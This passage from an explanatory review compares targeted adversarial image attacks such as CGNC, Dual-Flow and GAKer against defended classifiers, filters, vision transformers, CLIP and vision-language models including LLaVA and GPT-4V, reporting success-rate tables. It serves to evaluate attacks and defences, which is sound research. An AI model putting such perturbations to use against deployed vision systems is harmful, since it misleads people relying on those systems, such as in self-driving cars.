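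| Inception-v3, Dual-Flow | 74.0% | 55.1% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-152, SU per image | 12.8% | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-152, C-GSP | 40.5% | 15.3% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-152, CGNC | 58.4% | 24.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-152, Dual-Flow | 70.8% | 49.3% | 75.8% |

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, all three generators did better on the four "robust" ResNet-50s than on the ordinary victims, probably because ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 share a design. Even GAP, from 2017, reached 83.6% on one of these ResNet-50s when Fang and colleagues trained a separate generator for each target, but it reached only 4.5% on the defended Inception-ResNet-v2. The 83.6% result is therefore little evidence of how well GAP works against a defence.

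Dual-Flow kept its lead on the two adversarially trained networks, retaining at least 70% of its success while CGNC retained about 43%. Chen and colleagues think Dual-Flow depends less on the surrogate's decision boundaries because its perturbations contain more of the target class. The comparison fits that explanation, but Dual-Flow's much larger generator could also explain the difference.

CGNC's lead over C-GSP is less certain. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CGNC reached 22.5% on the defended Inception-ResNet-v2. Fang and colleagues report 18.0% for C-GSP in this setting, but Yang and colleagues had reported 32.2%. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues' figure for C-GSP is again higher than CGNC's, at 29.9% against 26.7%. Fang and colleagues may have trained C-GSP without its smoothing step, which would matter most on defended networks like this one.

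These defences all date from before 2020, so Dual-Flow's average of 62% to 67% on the six networks is weak evidence about the strongest ImageNet defences available in 2026. A more demanding test would use more than eight target classes and attack networks trained on multi-step adversarial examples with a perturbation limit close to the attacker's.

### Filtering the image first

Input preprocessing is meant to disrupt the perturbation before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself. JPEG compression represents small blocks of the image as sums of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, which removes fine detail. The rounding is coarser at lower quality settings. Smoothing filters replace each pixel with an average or median of its neighbours, and a Gaussian filter gives the nearest neighbours the most weight.

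Fang and colleagues applied these filters to CGNC's examples before passing them to DenseNet-121.

| Processing | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.98% | 85.66% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 61.94% | 82.94% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 58.35% | 77.38% |
| Median filter | 55.35% | 79.84% |
| Averaging filter | 45.94% | 69.25% |
| Gaussian filter | 43.03% | 64.44% |

JPEG compression at quality 70 lowered CGNC's success rates by five to eight percentage points, and Gaussian smoothing lowered them by about 20. The ranking of the filters makes sense if CGNC's patterns are fairly large, because compression mostly discards smaller details. C-GSP had lower success rates than CGNC under every filter tested. With ResNet-152 as the source model, C-GSP reached 43.21% after Gaussian smoothing and 53.03% after JPEG compression at quality 70.

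Chen and colleagues also tested Gaussian smoothing, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. Dual-Flow reached 52.99% and CGNC 28.27%. CGNC reached 43.03% in Fang and colleagues' test of the same two networks, so the filters probably differed in strength. Dual-Flow's result is therefore comparable only with the lower CGNC figure.

A stronger filter would block more attacks, but it would also blur ordinary photographs and make the classifier less accurate on them. Attack success alone is therefore not enough to judge a filter as a defence. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it when training the generator, as C-GSP does with Gaussian smoothing.

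### Training on examples with many targets

A many-target generator can also help defenders, who need many varied adversarial examples for adversarial training. Han and colleagues point out that the speed of the attack limits how useful this training can be. At the timings given earlier, a ten-step attack would take about 46 hours to make one example from each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. C-GSP would take a little over five hours, not counting its own training.

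Han and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 on examples from MAN. Its accuracy under attack rose from 10.58% to 81.14%, 17.74 points higher than with examples from the other methods they compared. Part of this gain may come from the variety of targets, since MAN's examples cover all ten classes. A network fine-tuned only on examples that target "ship" could learn to ignore ship-like patterns but still be easy to fool into predicting "horse".

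This is a reason to try the same approach with 1,000 classes, but the result may not carry over. If each image gets one target, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set gives 5,000 examples per target class. ImageNet gives only about 1,280, and the network has far more classes to tell apart, many of them very similar. Ignoring a faint terrier pattern on a photograph of another terrier breed is harder than ignoring traces of a ship on a photograph of a horse, because the network would have to separate the false details from similar real ones.

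The network may also learn to resist only the patterns that one generator produces. After the fine-tuning, an attacker could train a new generator against the updated network to find patterns that weren't in its training data. This would also be a problem with ten classes, but with 1,000 the attacker has many more targets to try and needs only one that the defender has neglected.

### Correcting the label afterwards

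Some systems can't just reject a suspicious image. A self-driving car that detects tampering with a stop sign still has to recognize it as a stop sign. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, try to recover the original label by attacking the adversarial example again. Their method uses the defender's access to the network's gradients to lower the network's confidence in the current label step by step until the label changes, then takes the new label as the correct one.

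The method relies on typical adversarial examples lying just beyond the boundary between the true class and the wrong one. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops there, so a small push can move the image back across. The method needs no training, but it assumes that every image it receives is adversarial, so it has to follow a separate detector. Ordinary images that pass the detector stay unaltered, an advantage over filtering.

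Morimoto and colleagues tested the method on images and speech with up to seven attacks and report consistent results, including on targeted examples. They also report difficulty with examples far from the decision boundary and with targeted examples whose target class had a low probability on the original image. Such targets need larger perturbations, so returning to the original class requires a larger change and is less certain.

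With 1,000 classes, nearly every randomly chosen target starts with a low probability. Attacks designed for transfer also push well past the surrogate's boundary so that other networks predict the target too. If the perturbation contains a strong viaduct pattern, lowering the confidence in "viaduct" might change the prediction to "steel arch bridge" instead of the original dog. The method is therefore more promising for minimal white-box attacks than for the generators described here. A direct test would apply it to examples from C-GSP or Dual-Flow and count how often the original label returned.

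### Vision transformers and CLIP

A convolutional layer combines each point of an image with its near neighbours, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them. Perturbations made on a convolutional surrogate might therefore fail on a transformer.

Attack success rates vary widely between transformers. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and eight targets, CGNC averaged 49.8% on six transformers and C-GSP averaged 30.8%. CGNC reached between 48.4% and 59.9% on five of them, close to its 58.4% on ordinary convolutional networks, but only 19.5% on the sixth, ViT-B/16. Its best result was on DeiT-B, which has nearly the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but was trained differently. The training procedure may therefore matter more for transfer than whether the model is a transformer.

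GAKer's tests, which use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, show the same gap between ViT and DeiT. They also include CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing its embedding with those of the class names.

| Attack and targets | ViT | DeiT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU per image, 200 known classes | 8.15% | 21.80% | 6.90% |
| C-GSP, 200 known classes | 16.36% | 29.35% | 6.71% |
| ESMA, 200 known classes | 28.01% | 55.45% | 24.08% |
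| GAKer, 200 known classes | 20.84% | 50.31% | 20.13% |
| C-GSP, 800 unknown classes | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| GAKer, 800 unknown classes | 1.44% | 4.99% | 4.36% |

ESMA did better than GAKer on all three models, but it can't target unknown classes. GAKer can, although its success rate on ViT fell from 20.84% for known classes to 1.44% for unknown ones, which is still well above chance. The rate for unknown classes was only 7% of the rate for known classes on ViT, compared with 28% on ResNet-152.

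The choice of surrogate affects these figures, as it does for convolutional victims. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, GAKer reached 3.36% on ViT for known classes and 0.51% for unknown ones. With DenseNet-121, it reached 22.15% and 2.60%, slightly better than with ResNet-50.

Yang and colleagues suggested that target patterns transfer between classifiers because the classifiers learned from the same photographs. CLIP learned from a different collection of captioned images, but ESMA and GAKer still reached their known targets on it more than 20% of the time. The patterns must therefore contain some features that models also learn from other training data. However, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on ResNet-152, so shared data or a shared design probably accounts for much of their usual success.

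### Asking a vision-language model

*Any Target Can be Offense* tested two vision-language models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which answer questions about images in words. The researchers asked each model whether a named class was in the image and required an answer that began with "Yes" or "No". They used three wordings of the question to reduce the influence of any one phrasing. They counted a targeted success when the model said the target class was present, and an untargeted success when it failed to recognise the original class.

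| Images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate | Qwen-VL accepts the target | LLaVA accepts the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, unknown classes | 8.15% | 7.02% |
| C-GSP, unknown classes | 12.50% | 13.85% |
| SU per image, unknown classes | 35.36% | 42.73% |
| GAKer, unknown classes | 52.60% | 56.45% |
| Unaltered, known classes | 10.33% | 7.42% |
| C-GSP, known classes | 36.57% | 34.35% |
| ESMA, known classes | 70.53% | 66.05% |
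| GAKer, known classes | 73.62% | 73.37% |

(The paper's text assigns GAKer's two rates for unknown classes to the opposite models.)

Even on unaltered images, the models accepted the wrong class 7% to 10% of the time. In the classification tests, unaltered images received the target label only about 0.02% of the time. If LLaVA's 7.02% rate held for every ImageNet class, it would accept about 70 absent classes for an ordinary photograph.

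Even these rates may be too low as a baseline. C-GSP can't target unknown classes, yet its examples raised LLaVA's acceptance rate from 7.02% to 13.85%. Perturbing an image seems to make the models more likely to answer "yes", whatever the question. GAKer's rates are far above this level too, so the target image clearly influences the answers.

Getting a "yes" from LLaVA is much easier than changing a classification, because the question names the target, which doesn't have to outscore 999 other classes. LLaVA can also answer "yes" for both the target and the original class, whereas a classifier's top prediction is a single class. For known classes, LLaVA answered "yes" for GAKer's target 73.37% of the time and failed to recognise the original class only 24.32% of the time. If both rates cover the same images, LLaVA must have answered "yes" for both classes in at least 49% of cases.

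The difference is clearest between CLIP and LLaVA, which uses a version of CLIP's image encoder. For unknown classes, GAKer succeeded 4.36% of the time when CLIP had to choose a class, but LLaVA accepted the target 56.45% of the time. The CLIP models may not be identical, and LLaVA has further layers, but most of this gap probably comes from LLaVA being asked an easier question.

The researchers also showed several examples to GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, in March 2024. In one, they had altered a picture of a sorrel horse so that the surrogate would classify it as a totem pole. When asked yes-or-no questions about the published examples, GPT-4V answered no for the original class and yes for the target. When asked for a one-sentence description, it described the target. This is a stricter test because the question doesn't name the target, but a few selected examples don't give a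 success rate. LLaVA, Qwen-VL and GPT-4V all date from 2023, so newer models may respond differently. A better measurement would ask current models for open descriptions of images aimed at hundreds of different classes, and count how often the descriptions mention the target and not the original object.
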